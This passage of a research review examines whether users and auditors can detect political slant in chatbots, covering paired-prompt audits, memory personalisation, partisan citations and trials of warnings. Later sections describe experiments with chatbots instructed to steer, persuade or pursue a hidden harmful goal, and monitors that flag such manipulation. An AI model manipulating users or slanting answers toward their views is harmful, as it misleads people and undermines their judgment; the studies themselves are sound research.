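Hall describes a later round, from late summer 2025, in *AI's Political Architecture*. Democrats saw a left lean in three of five major models, and Grok was rated furthest left, although its owner, Elon Musk, often complains about "woke" AI. People judging only by a company's reputation would have been unlikely to rate Grok that way. The ratings also changed with the text. When the researchers instructed models to be neutral, people, especially Republicans, saw less slant in the answers.

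Hall also reports that Democrats, Republicans and independents all gave higher quality ratings to answers that raters considered unslanted, and concludes that Americans seem to prefer neutral answers to ones that echo their views. Rathje and colleagues found that participants preferred agreeable chatbots to ones that challenged their beliefs. These findings can both hold, since someone who dislikes being challenged may still like a balanced answer best. However, Hall's result is partly circular if people tend to call an answer unslanted because they like it, as the ratings collected by Stray and colleagues suggest.

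### Whether being asked to look for slant explains the difference

Hall's participants were asked to judge slant, while Fisher and colleagues' participants were trying to learn about a subject or divide a budget and heard about bias only at the end. This difference may matter here, because people are more likely to find something when they are told to look for it. In Enke's experiment on missing numbers, a simple reminder cut neglect of the unseen numbers by about half.

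But the studies differ in other ways that could matter as much. Hall's raters were given answers to compare with each other. If one answer mentioned deterrence and another left it out, a rater could notice the omission without having to think of deterrence unprompted. An ordinary user has only one answer and would have to look for another.

The studies also covered different topics. Fisher and colleagues deliberately chose little-known ones, such as the Lacey Act, while Hall's team asked about matters such as school vouchers, transgender rights and the death penalty. Most American adults have heard both sides of the death penalty debate many times and can compare a chatbot's answer with what they have heard, but few know enough about the Lacey Act to do the same.

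Some of the slant in the Stanford study was also explicit. When asked about the death penalty, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba answered that the United States should abolish it because that "promotes fairness and shows that human life is always valuable". The answer didn't mention victims' families or deterrence. People rated it as left-leaning, but they may have been reacting to the recommendation rather than to the omissions. An answer that made no recommendation and gave only true facts supporting one side would have been a harder test.

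The average rating can lean clearly to the left even if most readers miss the slant. Suppose that 40 percent of raters say an answer leans left, 25 percent say it leans right and 35 percent say neither. With thousands of raters, the left lean would be statistically clear, even though 60 percent of them didn't report it. The Stanford study shows that a crowd can detect slant, which is useful for testing models, but it doesn't measure how likely a single user is to notice it.

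People can also misjudge a chatbot's slant when asked about it directly. In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (2026), people used a left-leaning or right-leaning chatbot to check headlines, and most of them correctly identified which way it leaned. But when they rated how far the chatbot's politics were from their own, the ratings from people with a like-minded chatbot overlapped a good deal with the ratings from people with an opposing one.

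In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026), participants knew from the instructions whether their chatbot represented Democrats or Republicans. Even so, 27 percent misjudged whether it had mostly agreed or disagreed with them. The share who judged correctly ranged from 54 to 96.5 percent across the four combinations of the chatbot's party and its stance. People should find it easier to judge whether a chatbot agrees with them than whether it is slanted, because they know their own views.

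To find out how much the instruction matters, researchers would have to show two groups the same chatbot answers and tell only one group to look for slant. Some of the answers would need to be neutral, because people who are looking for slant may notice more of it but also report it more often where there is none.

### Happy white faces and sad Black faces

Experiments on a different kind of AI suggest that people can miss a bias even when they can see all the evidence for it. *Racial Bias in AI Training Data* (2025) reports three online experiments in which 769 people looked at a prototype system for recognising emotions from faces. The system gave no written answers, so the results apply to chatbots only by analogy.

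Penn State's *Most users cannot identify AI bias, even in training data* reports three experiments in which participants saw a sample of a system's training images. In one, the happy faces were mostly white and the sad faces mostly Black, and a system trained on such images can learn to treat race as a sign of emotion. In another, all the faces were white. When the researchers asked whether the system treated every racial group equally, most participants in all three experiments noticed no bias.

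Participants did notice bias when the system made visible mistakes, such as misreading the expressions of Black people while reading those of white people correctly. Cheng Chen, the lead author, says that people who see such biased performance ignore the training images and judge by the results. A viewer can recognise a misread smile by looking at one face, much as a user can check one false statement, but has to compare the groups to notice the skew in the training images.

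Some participants may have noticed that the happy faces were white without realising that this could affect how the system worked. Because participants were asked about unequal treatment, these people would have been counted as missing the bias. Their problem would have been not knowing how AI learns, which a lesson might correct more easily than inattention.

Black participants were more likely than white participants to see bias, mainly when the images used Black faces to represent unhappiness. They correctly noticed a slant against their own group that others missed, so people who see bias against their own side are not always mistaken. An opponent of the rent law, for example, may be the first to notice that an answer has left out the lost flats.

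### What a suspicion is worth

The rates from Fisher and colleagues' experiment give a rough idea of how far users could rely on their own suspicions. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 answers are slanted. Users with those rates would recognise 54 of them, but would also suspect 135 of the 900 neutral answers. Only 54 of the 189 answers they suspected, or 29 percent, would be slanted. If half of the 1,000 answers were slanted, that share would rise to 78 percent.

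Fisher and colleagues' participants judged whole conversations, so the rates of noticing slant and of false alarms could be quite different for single answers. Whatever those rates are, a user's suspicion is less likely to be correct when slant is rare. It is a better reason to compare the answer with another account than to reject it. When users agree with a slanted answer, they may not become suspicious at all.

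Suspicion doesn't always reduce influence, either. Cheng and colleagues gave participants AI-written advice but told some of them that it came from a person. People trusted the advice less when they were told it came from an AI, but sycophantic advice influenced them just as much. By contrast, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) found in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* that ChatGPT persuaded people 28 percent less if a message had told them beforehand that it was biased against their party. That message specified the direction of the bias and gave people a reason to argue back. But the chatbot had instructions to stay truthful while arguing for the consensus among economists, so people who resisted it were not necessarily judging better.

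## Audits that find slant by comparing many answers

In Fisher and colleagues' experiment, about half of the people who used a slanted chatbot noticed its slant, and each had only their own conversations to judge from. Auditors have an easier task because they can ask a chatbot the same question many times and change one thing at a time, such as the side the question comes from or the account that sends it. Averaging the answers can then show differences too small to notice in a single answer. How to interpret that average depends on what the auditors compare the answers with and on who or what scores them.

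### The same request from both sides

One method is to ask a chatbot to do the same job for two opposing sides. Anthropic calls this "paired prompts" and describes an automated version of it in *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025). The test has five steps:

1. The testers choose a disputed topic and a task, such as writing a persuasive essay.
2. They write two prompts that set the same task from opposite sides. One of Anthropic's pairs concerns Democratic and Republican healthcare policies.
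3. The chatbot answers each prompt separately.
4. Another model, the grader, reads both answers and decides whether the first is better, the second is better or the two are similarly helpful.
5. The chatbot's score is the percentage of pairs that the grader considers similarly helpful.

According to Anthropic's technical notes, *Political Even-handedness Evaluation*, the grader judges arguments by their evidence and persuasiveness, and explanations by their coverage, clarity and accuracy. A model that wrote three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would get a low score. Anthropic also measures how often a model refuses a request and how often it acknowledges opposing views.

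The 2025 test used 1,350 pairs on 150 topics in American politics. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97 percent for even-handedness, xAI's Grok 4 scored 96, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 95 and 94. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 89 and Meta's Llama 4 scored 66. Claude Opus 4.1 acknowledged opposing views more often than any other model, but in only 46 percent of its answers. A model can score high on even-handedness without acknowledging opposing views, because two equally one-sided essays count as even-handed.

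Paired prompts therefore test whether a chatbot helps both sides equally well. A chatbot that writes equally good essays for and against the rent law passes the test, but a resident who asks how the law has turned out could still get the answer that leaves out the lost flats. Paired prompts can't test that question because it takes no side, so it has no opposite to pair it with.

Equal treatment is also a poor standard when the evidence is unequal. If twenty good studies support one position and two support the other, a model that accurately describes the research behind each will give a fuller answer for the first. A grader that expects evidence of similar strength may mark the model down for this.

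OpenAI used a related design in October 2025. Its test had about 500 questions on 100 topics, five for each topic, ranging from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. In the neutral question on immigration, the user asks what role the border plays in security, humanitarian concerns and economic interests. In the charged conservative version, the user says that the country is being invaded and asks why the military isn't making the border safer.

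A grader, GPT-5 thinking, scored each answer from 0 (no bias) to 1 on five kinds of bias. One of them, asymmetric coverage, is close to what slant means here. Neutral and mildly slanted questions produced little bias, while charged ones produced a moderate amount. Charged liberal questions produced more bias than charged conservative ones.

Anthropic's test compares two answers with each other, while OpenAI's grader compares each answer with the company's own standard of objectivity, which its staff illustrated with ideal answers. Even those ideal answers scored above zero for bias under the strict grading rules. OpenAI's test leaves out web search, so it can't detect slant that comes from the pages a chatbot retrieves.

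### Companies that test their own products

Anthropic and OpenAI both have a commercial interest in the results. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* describes a US executive order that seeks to limit federal purchases to models that show "ideological neutrality". Fortune (2025) notes that Anthropic publicised its neutrality as the Trump administration intensified its campaign against "woke AI". OpenAI reported that its new models showed about 30 percent less bias than its earlier ones, which also gives people a reason to use the new models.

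Two competitors scored slightly higher than Anthropic's own models, so its results don't look like simple self-promotion. But the conditions weren't equal, because Claude ran with its usual hidden instructions, which tell it to be balanced on political subjects, while GPT-5 ran without any such instructions. Gemini also ran without them and got the highest score, so the lack of instructions can't fully explain GPT-5's lower score.

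Brookings criticises OpenAI's and Anthropic's tests for a lack of transparency and asks whether developers could game them. The transparency criticism applies more to OpenAI, because Anthropic published its prompts and its instructions to the grader. Publishing them lets outsiders repeat the test but also makes it easier for developers to train a model to pass.

Using a company's own model as the grader raises a further doubt. Anthropic had GPT-5 grade a sample, and it agreed with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 92 percent of pairs. But most pairs were even-handed, so the graders would often agree by chance. Two graders who each labeled 90 percent of pairs even-handed at random would agree 82 percent of the time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.55, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Human graders agreed less often, on 85 percent of pairs in a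 similar test.

The two graders differed most about Llama 4. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* explains that GPT-5 sometimes accepted a pair as even-handed when one answer said only that the issue was complex and people disagreed. Claude marked such pairs as uneven because only one side had received real help. Both readings of "even-handed" are possible, and a model that often dodges questions will score higher under GPT-5's reading than under Claude's.

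Anthropic's later models have scored at least as high. In April 2026, Anthropic reported 95 percent for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6. *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026), from the automated news site The Stochastic Parrot, says the company reported 99 percent for its 5.5 models in October, and that the pages the site consulted didn't give the number of pairs or name the grader. The site also ran 36 pairs of its own. A grader from outside Anthropic rated two of the 5.5 models even-handed on 34 to 36 of the pairs. A test this small can't confirm the 99 percent, because a model with a true rate of 95 percent would pass all 36 pairs about one time in six.

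OpenAI also applied its method to real conversations and estimated that less than 0.01 percent of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. That figure includes answers about recipes and computer code, where political bias could hardly arise. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026), which analysed 250,000 conversations from one week, found that 5.75 percent of American conversations with Claude touched on politics, public policy or social issues. If the same were true of ChatGPT, 0.01 percent of all responses would be about 0.17 percent of the political ones. If all the biased responses were about elections or voting, which made up 0.51 percent of Claude's conversations, the rate among responses on those topics would be about 2 percent.

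### Asking from 160 people's own accounts

Company tests mostly send questions to a model that has no information about the person asking. In everyday use, ChatGPT's memory draws on earlier conversations, even when the user hasn't asked it to remember anything. In the four days before the November 2026 midterm elections, the Algorithms+Elections Project at Princeton University measured how this affects political answers. Its report, *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), describes an audit with 160 ChatGPT users in five states with competitive Senate races.

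The participants told the researchers their politics, which the researchers never shared with ChatGPT, and then installed a browser extension that sent a set of questions through their own accounts. Some questions asked where the Senate candidates stood on an issue or how tariffs had affected the country. Others asked for voting advice, such as whom to vote for in Texas if the cost of living mattered most.

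The extension sent each question twice with memory on and twice with memory off. The repeats were necessary because ChatGPT's answers vary even when the question and memory setting stay the same. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two answers to the same question differ in slant by an average of 0.6 points when the memory setting is the same, and by 0.7 points when it is different. Memory then accounts for the extra 0.1 points, and the rest is ordinary variation.

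Two AI models, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1, rated the answers from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side). They received the four answers to a question together, in random order, with no indication of which ones had used memory.

Turning memory on widened the differences in slant by 0.12 standard deviations, or about 0.1 points on the seven-point scale. It also made the answers that Democrats and Republicans got slightly more favourable to their own party, by 0.10 standard deviations on average.

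The AI judges found an outright recommendation of a candidate in only 2 of 576 answers to questions about how to vote, both with memory on. The researchers found no substantial differences in sources or tone, and concluded that the slant seems to come from what the answers emphasise. That conclusion rests partly on ruling out other explanations, so it is less certain than the shift itself. Tameez (2026), in a Nieman Lab item with the same title as the report, also quotes findings that answers with memory were 3 percent shorter and cited government websites slightly less often.

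Two of the project's examples show that shifting an answer towards the user's side can make it more or less balanced. A Democrat in Michigan who cared most about protecting democracy got an answer that judges rated 0 (neutral) without memory and −3 (one-sided) with it. The answer with memory recommended the Democratic candidate. A Republican in Ohio who cared most about drug prices got an answer rated −1.5 without memory and 0 with it.

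The project's figure of 0.12 measures how much further apart the ratings were when only one answer used memory. It doesn't measure whether answers with memory were further from zero, so it doesn't establish the project's claim that personalised answers "contain more partisan slant".

A single participant could not have found this pattern by reading the answers their own account normally produces. Even if they turned memory off and asked again, they would struggle to separate its effect from ordinary variation. If the two answers varied independently and as widely as the ratings as a whole, the one with memory would be closer to the user's side about 53 times in 100, compared with 50 if memory had no effect. Answers to the same question probably vary less than that, which would make the shift easier to find, but finding it would still take many repeats.

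The researchers call the analysis preliminary and say the numbers may change. The participants were willing to install an extension that recorded their answers, and they asked the researchers' questions, some of which people may rarely ask in practice. Americans ask Claude whom or what to vote for in only about 0.01 percent of their conversations with it, according to Anthropic's analysis of its own users. Even with memory off, a chatbot can often access a user's full name and approximate location, so the comparison may miss some personalisation.

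The judges were also AI models, and one came from the company whose chatbot was being tested. A constant slant in a judge would have little effect on the comparison between answers with and without memory. If a judge rated every answer half a point too far to the left, the difference between the two would stay the same, but the ratings of single answers, such as the 0 for the Ohio answer, would be off by half a point.

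Other researchers simulate users, which lets them ask far more questions. MIT CSAIL's *Peering inside political AI* describes a study of the 2024 election that collected over 16 million responses from 12 models in four months. In *AI Pandering* (2026), language models played users with different political views in conversations with ChatGPT and Grok.

Before the 2026 midterms, the LLM Election Observatory asked chatbots a fixed set of questions every few days, varying details such as the user's party and location (Abazorius, 2026, *Q&A*). Its researchers thought it was too early for firm conclusions about systematic bias, according to Hsu's *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections*. A simulated user can state a party in one sentence but lacks the months of conversations from which a chatbot might infer a real user's party.

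### Links to partisan sites that look like local news

In September 2026, Politico published *'Pink Slime' Is Infecting AI Chatbots Ahead of the Midterms*, an audit of chatbots' citations by analysts at NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources. "Pink slime" is a nickname for partisan websites that present themselves as local news. The analysts asked seven chatbots election questions and checked whether the answers cited any of twelve such sites, six left-leaning and six right-leaning. Of the 168 answers, 48.2 percent cited at least one of the sites. Only one answer identified a cited site as partisan.

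Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) gives examples from Alaska's Senate race. American Independent Media, which publishes left-leaning sites, was behind The Alaska Independent, and One Nation, a Republican-aligned group, was behind The Alaska Navigator. Neither site's name reveals who was behind it, and a real local newspaper, the Juneau Independent, had to explain that it had no connection with The Alaska Independent.

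A voter who followed such a link could confirm that the page exists and contains the claim, so the answer would pass both source checks. But the voter still wouldn't know that a political organisation had chosen which stories to publish unless they looked up the publisher, and nothing in the answer suggests doing so. In 7.7 percent of the answers, a partisan site was the only source named in the text itself.

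The rates ranged from 70.8 percent for ChatGPT to 29.2 percent for Grok. If each chatbot gave 24 answers, as the percentages imply, the counts were 17 and 7. The gap between those two is probably real, but most of the chatbots in between were too close to rank. Left-leaning sites appeared in 36.3 percent of answers and right-leaning ones in 11.9 percent. NewsGuard noted that the progressive networks published much more often during the period, which may be why the chatbots cited them more.

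NewsGuard has a financial interest in the problem, since it sells a $4.95-a-month browser extension that shows its ratings inside ChatGPT and Gemini. The analysts built their questions around the twelve sites, so the 48.2 percent doesn't measure how often an ordinary election question leads to one. They also didn't measure whether the answers were slanted, and a chatbot can use an accurate fact from a partisan site in a balanced answer.

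### Summaries that tone down partisan articles

A chatbot can also reduce the slant in political material. In *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias*, Xia, Batorski and colleagues (2026) tested the summary features in the browsers Google Chrome, Microsoft Edge and Perplexity's Comet. They collected summaries of 13,777 articles from 15 American news outlets, five left-leaning, five centrist and five right-leaning. They then used a language model to label the political lean of each article and summary.

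On average, 28.3 percent of left-leaning articles and 33.3 percent of right-leaning articles got a less slanted summary. Of the neutral articles, 94.7 percent got a neutral summary. A browser reduced the slant of about 1,650 articles and introduced slant into about 440. So for these outlets, reading the summary instead of the article was more likely to reduce a reader's exposure to slanted language than to increase it.

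The browsers treated the two parties differently, neutralising 41.2 percent of articles favourable to Republicans but only 22.6 percent of articles unfavourable to them. About five of the original articles were unfavourable to Republicans for every favourable one. If we apply those two rates and ignore neutral articles that gained a slant, the ratio among the summaries rises to about 6.6 to one. So although many summaries were more neutral than their articles, those that stayed partisan leaned more heavily against Republicans as a group.

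Edge also reduced the slant of 53 percent of right-leaning articles but only 34 percent of left-leaning ones, while Chrome and Comet treated the two sides about equally. Xia and colleagues think the difference between the parties may simply reflect how articles express praise and criticism. For example, dropping an enthusiastic adjective makes a summary neutral, but a summary that reports a politician's criminal charges stays unfavourable even in plain wording.

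The study compares each summary with its source article and bases its labels on framing, tone and evaluative language. A summary that removes an article's praise for the rent law can therefore count as less biased than the article, even if both leave out the condominium conversions.

On factual accuracy, as distinct from slant, the source article supported 82.8 percent of the sentences in an average summary and contradicted 2.5 percent. The remaining 14.7 percent contained something the article neither confirmed nor contradicted, often background information the browser had added.

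These results seem to conflict with those of Alessa and colleagues, whose smaller or older models changed the framing of about a quarter of the texts. But a change in framing can add slant or remove it. When a summary makes a hostile article neutral, Alessa and colleagues count it as a change, while the other study counts it as an improvement.

### Why tests of the same chatbot disagree

*Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* (Schaul, June 2026) reports a Washington Post test in which leading models differed sharply. According to Ainauten's summary, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80 percent of its answers and only right-leaning ones in one answer. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro included arguments from both sides more than 90 percent of the time. The Decoder adds that Claude Opus 4.8 gave only left-leaning arguments in 43 percent of its answers and both sides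 in the other 57 percent.

The Post limited answers to 30 words and sent the questions straight to the models, without personalisation. A chatbot that would normally give each side a paragraph has to cut most of that to fit the limit. Gemini still nearly always included both sides, so the limit didn't make one-sided answers inevitable. But it may have made the other models seem more one-sided than they are when they have more room.

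Brookings used political quizzes instead. It gave seven chatbots the Political Compass Test, which has 62 statements to agree or disagree with, and a 16-question quiz from the Pew Research Center. If a chatbot refused to choose an answer, the researchers repeated the instruction up to five times. Most chose after one or two reminders, but Gemini never did, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 often refused. A quiz can't measure the slant of a chatbot that won't choose, so these results reveal little about Gemini, which looked like the most balanced model in the Post's test.

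The two quizzes also gave different results for Grok. On the Political Compass Test, it had moved noticeably to the right since an earlier round, but Pew's quiz classed it as an "establishment liberal". In the Post's test, a later version gave more right-leaning answers than any other model, but it still gave exclusively left-leaning ones more often. The American raters in Hall's study rated Grok the furthest left of five major models, while Anthropic's grader rated it even-handed on 96 percent of pairs. Some of these differences may come from changes to Grok between tests, but the tests also measured different things. A chatbot can agree with conservative statements in a quiz, list liberal arguments when asked an open question and still write equally good essays for both sides.

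Arya, a chatbot from the right-wing platform Gab, is a more extreme case. Brookings found that it gave conservative answers to almost every quiz question, and Pew's quiz put it in the most right-wing category. But in the Post's test, it gave a left-leaning argument twelve times more often than a right-leaning one. Gab may have changed the model in the months between the tests. It may also have trained Arya to state conservative positions without changing which arguments it produces when a question offers no list of answers. Even within the quizzes, Arya's answers to 42.5 percent of the questions varied across three attempts.

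Researchers can also compare a chatbot's advice with the choices of real politicians. The University of Copenhagen describes a Danish study, led by Stephanie Brandl, that created fictitious voters from real candidates' answers to a newspaper questionnaire. The chatbots recommended the Red–Green Alliance, the Moderates and Liberal Alliance disproportionately often. Some models never named the Conservative People's Party, Venstre or the Denmark Democrats as a first choice.

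A left-right scale would partly hide the bias this study found, because the three favoured parties come from the left, the centre and the right. The average recommendation could look balanced even while some parties disappeared from the recommendations. When the researchers had the models answer such questionnaires themselves, every model came out in the centre or left of it. Liberties' *Should AI Tell You Who to Vote For?* (2026) used a similar method before the Hungarian election, with sets of beliefs that matched each party's positions, and concluded that ChatGPT and Gemini did not give reliable guidance.

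| Test | Baseline | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The answer to the opposite request | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| OpenAI | The company's standard of objectivity | GPT-5 thinking |
| Algorithms+Elections Project | The same question in the same account, without memory | Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 |
| Xia and colleagues | The source article | A language model |
| Brookings | The political scale of each quiz | The quiz's scoring rules |
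| University of Copenhagen | Voters built from real candidates' answers | A count of the parties recommended |

Suppose a chatbot's answer about the rent law gives three benefits and one drawback. An auditor who expects equal numbers of arguments for and against will call it slanted towards the law. A second auditor, who compares it with a tenants' leaflet that lists only benefits, will say the chatbot reduced the slant. A third, who turns on the chatbot's memory and gets the same answer, will find no effect of personalisation. All three can be right, because each is testing for something different.

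The judge matters most when an audit is used to place a chatbot on the political spectrum. If a judge treats a widely accepted finding as a left-leaning argument because mostly Democrats cite it, a chatbot that reports the finding will score as left-leaning. In a comparison of two answers to the same question, much of this error cancels out because the judge applies the same standard to both. It doesn't cancel if the judge is better at noticing missing arguments for the rent law than missing arguments against it, because the judge could then rate two equally selective answers differently.

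## Trials of warnings and short lessons

Auditors can find slant by comparing hundreds of answers, but a user with one answer often gets only a line of small print saying that the chatbot can make mistakes. Researchers have tested whether such warnings, longer ones, live alerts and short lessons help. The results conflict. In one large study, warnings did not weaken the influence of biased writing suggestions, while in another, a four-sentence warning cut a chatbot's influence by about half.

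### Warnings about errors

Most research on warnings concerns hallucination and other errors. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews 18 studies of people using AI for tasks such as medical decisions and product searches. It distinguishes between doubting an answer, checking it and relying on it, which researchers often mix up. A user can doubt an answer and still act on it, or check it and miss the error.

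General warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects in the review. The standard notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how medical students used its diagnostic advice. More specific information looked more promising. In one study covering three kinds of task, people caught more errors after reading a description of where the AI tended to fail. Links to sources also reduced reliance on wrong answers, but explanations sometimes made people rely more on both right and wrong answers.

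A general warning can still work if people can check the answer themselves. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026), participants played doctors diagnosing an invented disease from pictures of dark and light cells. The diagnosis depended only on which colour was more common. A simulated AI always gave wrong advice for one kind of sample, which had 60 percent dark cells and 40 percent light ones.

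In an experiment with 198 people, half read a warning that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes. They misdiagnosed about 17 percent of those samples, compared with about 30 percent in the group without the warning. When the researchers switched the AI off, the warned group still made about half as many of these errors as the other group. In a further experiment, however, even warned participants made more errors with the AI's help than people who worked without the AI.

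These participants could see the cells and the AI's advice on the same screen, so once warned, they could check the advice just by looking at the cells again. Readers of a slanted answer can't check it this way, because the facts it leaves out aren't on the screen.

### Biased suggestions that warnings did not counter

Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues tested warnings about slant in an autocomplete tool (*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, Science Advances, March 2026). The two experiments had 2,582 participants in total (Dolan, 2026, *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*).

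In the first, 1,485 people wrote a short essay about standardised tests in education. Some wrote without help. Others saw suggestions of about 24 words from GPT-3.5, which they could add by pressing the tab key. The researchers had set the model to favour standardised tests. On a five-point scale, people who saw the suggestions ended up nearly half a point more in favour of the tests than those who wrote alone. The shift also appeared among the roughly 30 percent who accepted none of the suggested text.

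Another group read the AI's arguments as a list before writing. The list had a weaker effect than the suggestions, so something about writing alongside the AI added to the shift.

The second experiment, with 1,097 people and GPT-4, covered the death penalty, voting rights for people with felony convictions, genetically modified organisms and fracking. The researchers had recorded participants' opinions weeks earlier. Opinions again moved towards the AI's side among people who saw its biased suggestions, but not in the control group. Most people who saw the suggestions called the AI reasonable and balanced, and most denied that it had influenced them.

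Some participants in this experiment were warned about the bias before writing, and others were told about it immediately afterwards. Neither reduced the shift. Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, says in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write* that they told people "to be careful, that the AI is going to be (or was) biased", but the article itself describes a warning about misinformation. The difference could matter because people warned about misinformation may look for false statements, and a suggestion can be one-sided without containing any.

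### A warning that models can be told to persuade

Orchinik and Rand (2026) had much better results in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*. They ran two experiments with 3,208 Americans. Participants gave their opinion on a political question, talked for at least three exchanges with a chatbot instructed to change their minds, and gave their opinion again. In the first experiment, GPT-4.1 discussed housing policy, using either facts or emotional appeals. In the second, Grok 4.5 discussed one of fifteen subjects, such as the minimum wage or gun purchases.

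Before the conversation, some participants read a warning that language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced. According to the warning, models sometimes make honest mistakes but can also be "prompted" to persuade or manipulate, and their answers may present selected facts or stress only one side. Unlike the usual notice about mistakes, this warning also describes slant.

Across both experiments, people who saw a warning changed their opinions 48 percent less than those who didn't (95 percent confidence interval: 37 to 60 percent). Orchinik and Rand calculated a percentage for each topic and style of argument, then averaged the percentages. Measured in points, the reduction looks smaller. People without a warning moved by an average of 8.4 points on a 100-point scale, and warnings reduced this by an average of 2.1 points, or a quarter. Both calculations are legitimate,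 because an average of percentages need not equal the percentage calculated from two averages. The 8.4 is also very uncertain, with a confidence interval from 0.5 to 16.3.

Some of the 8.4 points may have come about without persuasion, because people who give an extreme answer once tend to give a milder one the next time, even if nobody has argued with them. The chatbot argued against each participant's first answer unless it was near the middle of the scale, so this change would look like persuasion. It affects warned and unwarned people alike, so the reduction of 2.1 points is still a fair estimate of the warnings' effect.

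In the second experiment, some participants were also told which way the chatbot would argue. This specific warning reduced opinion change by 3.5 points and the general one by 3.2, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But the experiment was too small to rule out a difference, in either direction, almost as large as the whole effect of a warning. A rough calculation from the published figures gives a range from about 3 points in favour of the specific warning to nearly 3 points in favour of the general one.

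### Why the two studies disagree

| | Williams-Ceci and colleagues | Orchinik and Rand |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Writing an essay with suggested text | Talking with a chatbot |
| Source of the bias | The researchers set the suggestions to favour one side | The researchers told the chatbot to change the user's opinion |
| Content of the warning | Be careful, the AI is biased | Models can be told to persuade and may select information |
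| Time of the warning | Before or after writing | Before the conversation |
| Result | No detectable protection | 48 percent less opinion change |

Timing can't explain why the two studies disagree, because both warned people beforehand. According to Dolan, Williams-Ceci wonders whether warnings would work if they appeared in the moment, next to the biased suggestions. Such warnings may work for autocomplete, but the other study's warning worked even though people saw it beforehand.

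The writing task is a more likely explanation. Williams-Ceci and colleagues showed that suggestions during writing influenced people more than a list of arguments for the same side. People may come to believe what they have written, either to be consistent or because they take their own words as evidence of what they think. A warning about the AI would then do little, because the words seem to be their own. This mechanism is conjecture, because the experiments weren't designed to identify it. It also doesn't easily explain the shift among people who accepted no suggestions, although they may still have written with the AI's arguments in mind.

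People can also argue with a chatbot, which they can't do with autocomplete. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) provides some evidence that this matters. In the study, 2,144 Americans read different messages about ChatGPT, then talked with it about an economic misconception they held. Those who got the strongest warning of political bias wrote more and argued more, but they didn't become more dismissive. No one has tested whether a warning works less well when people can't reply.

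The wording of the warning may matter too. One of DiGiuseppe and Robison's messages, which was politically neutral, said that AI can be biased despite its designers' efforts to balance it, and that people should treat it as one of several "helpful tools rather than definitive sources of truth" on disputed subjects. According to their tables, this message changed the outcome by only 0.026 points on a scale from 0 to 4, compared with no message. People without a message moved by 1.20 points. Given the margin of error, the neutral message is unlikely to have reduced that movement by more than about 17 percent, far less than the 48 percent reduction in the other study.

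Both warnings were general and left out which side the AI favoured. But the neutral message mentioned the designers' efforts to be fair, while Orchinik and Rand told people that the model might have a motive. People may resist more when they suspect an intention to persuade them than when they hear of a technical flaw. This would also fit the failure of the autocomplete warning, if it mentioned bias but no intention. To test this, researchers would have to give people different warnings before the same conversation.

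The autocomplete experiment may also have been too small to detect a modest benefit. A reduction of 2.1 points on a 100-point scale equals about 0.08 points on a five-point scale, and an experiment that split 1,097 people between several groups could easily miss an effect that small. Researchers would have had a better chance of noticing if the warning had halved a shift of nearly half a point.

Participants may also have guessed what the researchers wanted. Someone who has just read that a chatbot may manipulate them could be reluctant to say they changed their mind. The autocomplete researchers hid the purpose of their survey by including unrelated questions. Orchinik and Rand's first experiment included a donation decision, which is harder to fake than an opinion, but their main result combined it with the opinion questions.

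### Alerts during the conversation

*AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) tested timing directly. The 150 participants planned a trip to Paris and researched a presentation about social media with a chatbot that tried to steer them ten times. In one case, it described one hotel in two or three warm sentences and another in a single plain sentence. The favoured hotel cost more and had lower Google ratings, which participants could have discovered by following the links.

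In two groups, an animated dog barked and named the suspected tactic when a separate AI model detected manipulation. Users in one group could dismiss the alert, while those in the other had to write a reply before they could continue. Two more groups read about the tactics beforehand, and one of these also had to write an example. A control group got no help.

People in the control group followed the chatbot's steering 71.7 percent of the time. The dismissible alerts reduced this to 53.7 percent and were the only version with a statistically significant effect. When people had to write a reply, the rate was 63.0 percent, which did not differ significantly from either rate. Each group had only about 30 people, so the experiment can't show that requiring a reply made the alerts less effective. It also can't isolate the effect of timing, because the alerts identified the particular message to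 doubt, which no advance briefing can do.

Participants could flag any message they thought manipulative, but 80 percent never flagged one. The alerts reduced compliance without increasing flagging or the awareness people reported afterwards. Poonsiriwong and colleagues conclude that recognising manipulation and resisting it may be separate, which fits Fisher and colleagues' finding that people who noticed a chatbot's bias were influenced about as much as those who didn't. A simpler possible reason for the lack of flags is that people saw no point in flagging a message that had just set off an alert.

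*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) tested a more detailed alert with 488 people. Participants asked for advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden goal. Some saw alerts that labelled manipulative messages, highlighted the wording, named the tactic and explained what hidden goal it might serve. Their beliefs moved 78 percent less towards the chatbot's goal than those of people without this help.

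That is the largest effect in any of these trials, but the help was also the most explicit, showing people what the chatbot was doing and why. In an early version, the chatbot's manipulation was so obvious that people recognised it on their own and had little interest in the alerts, so the researchers made the manipulation subtler.

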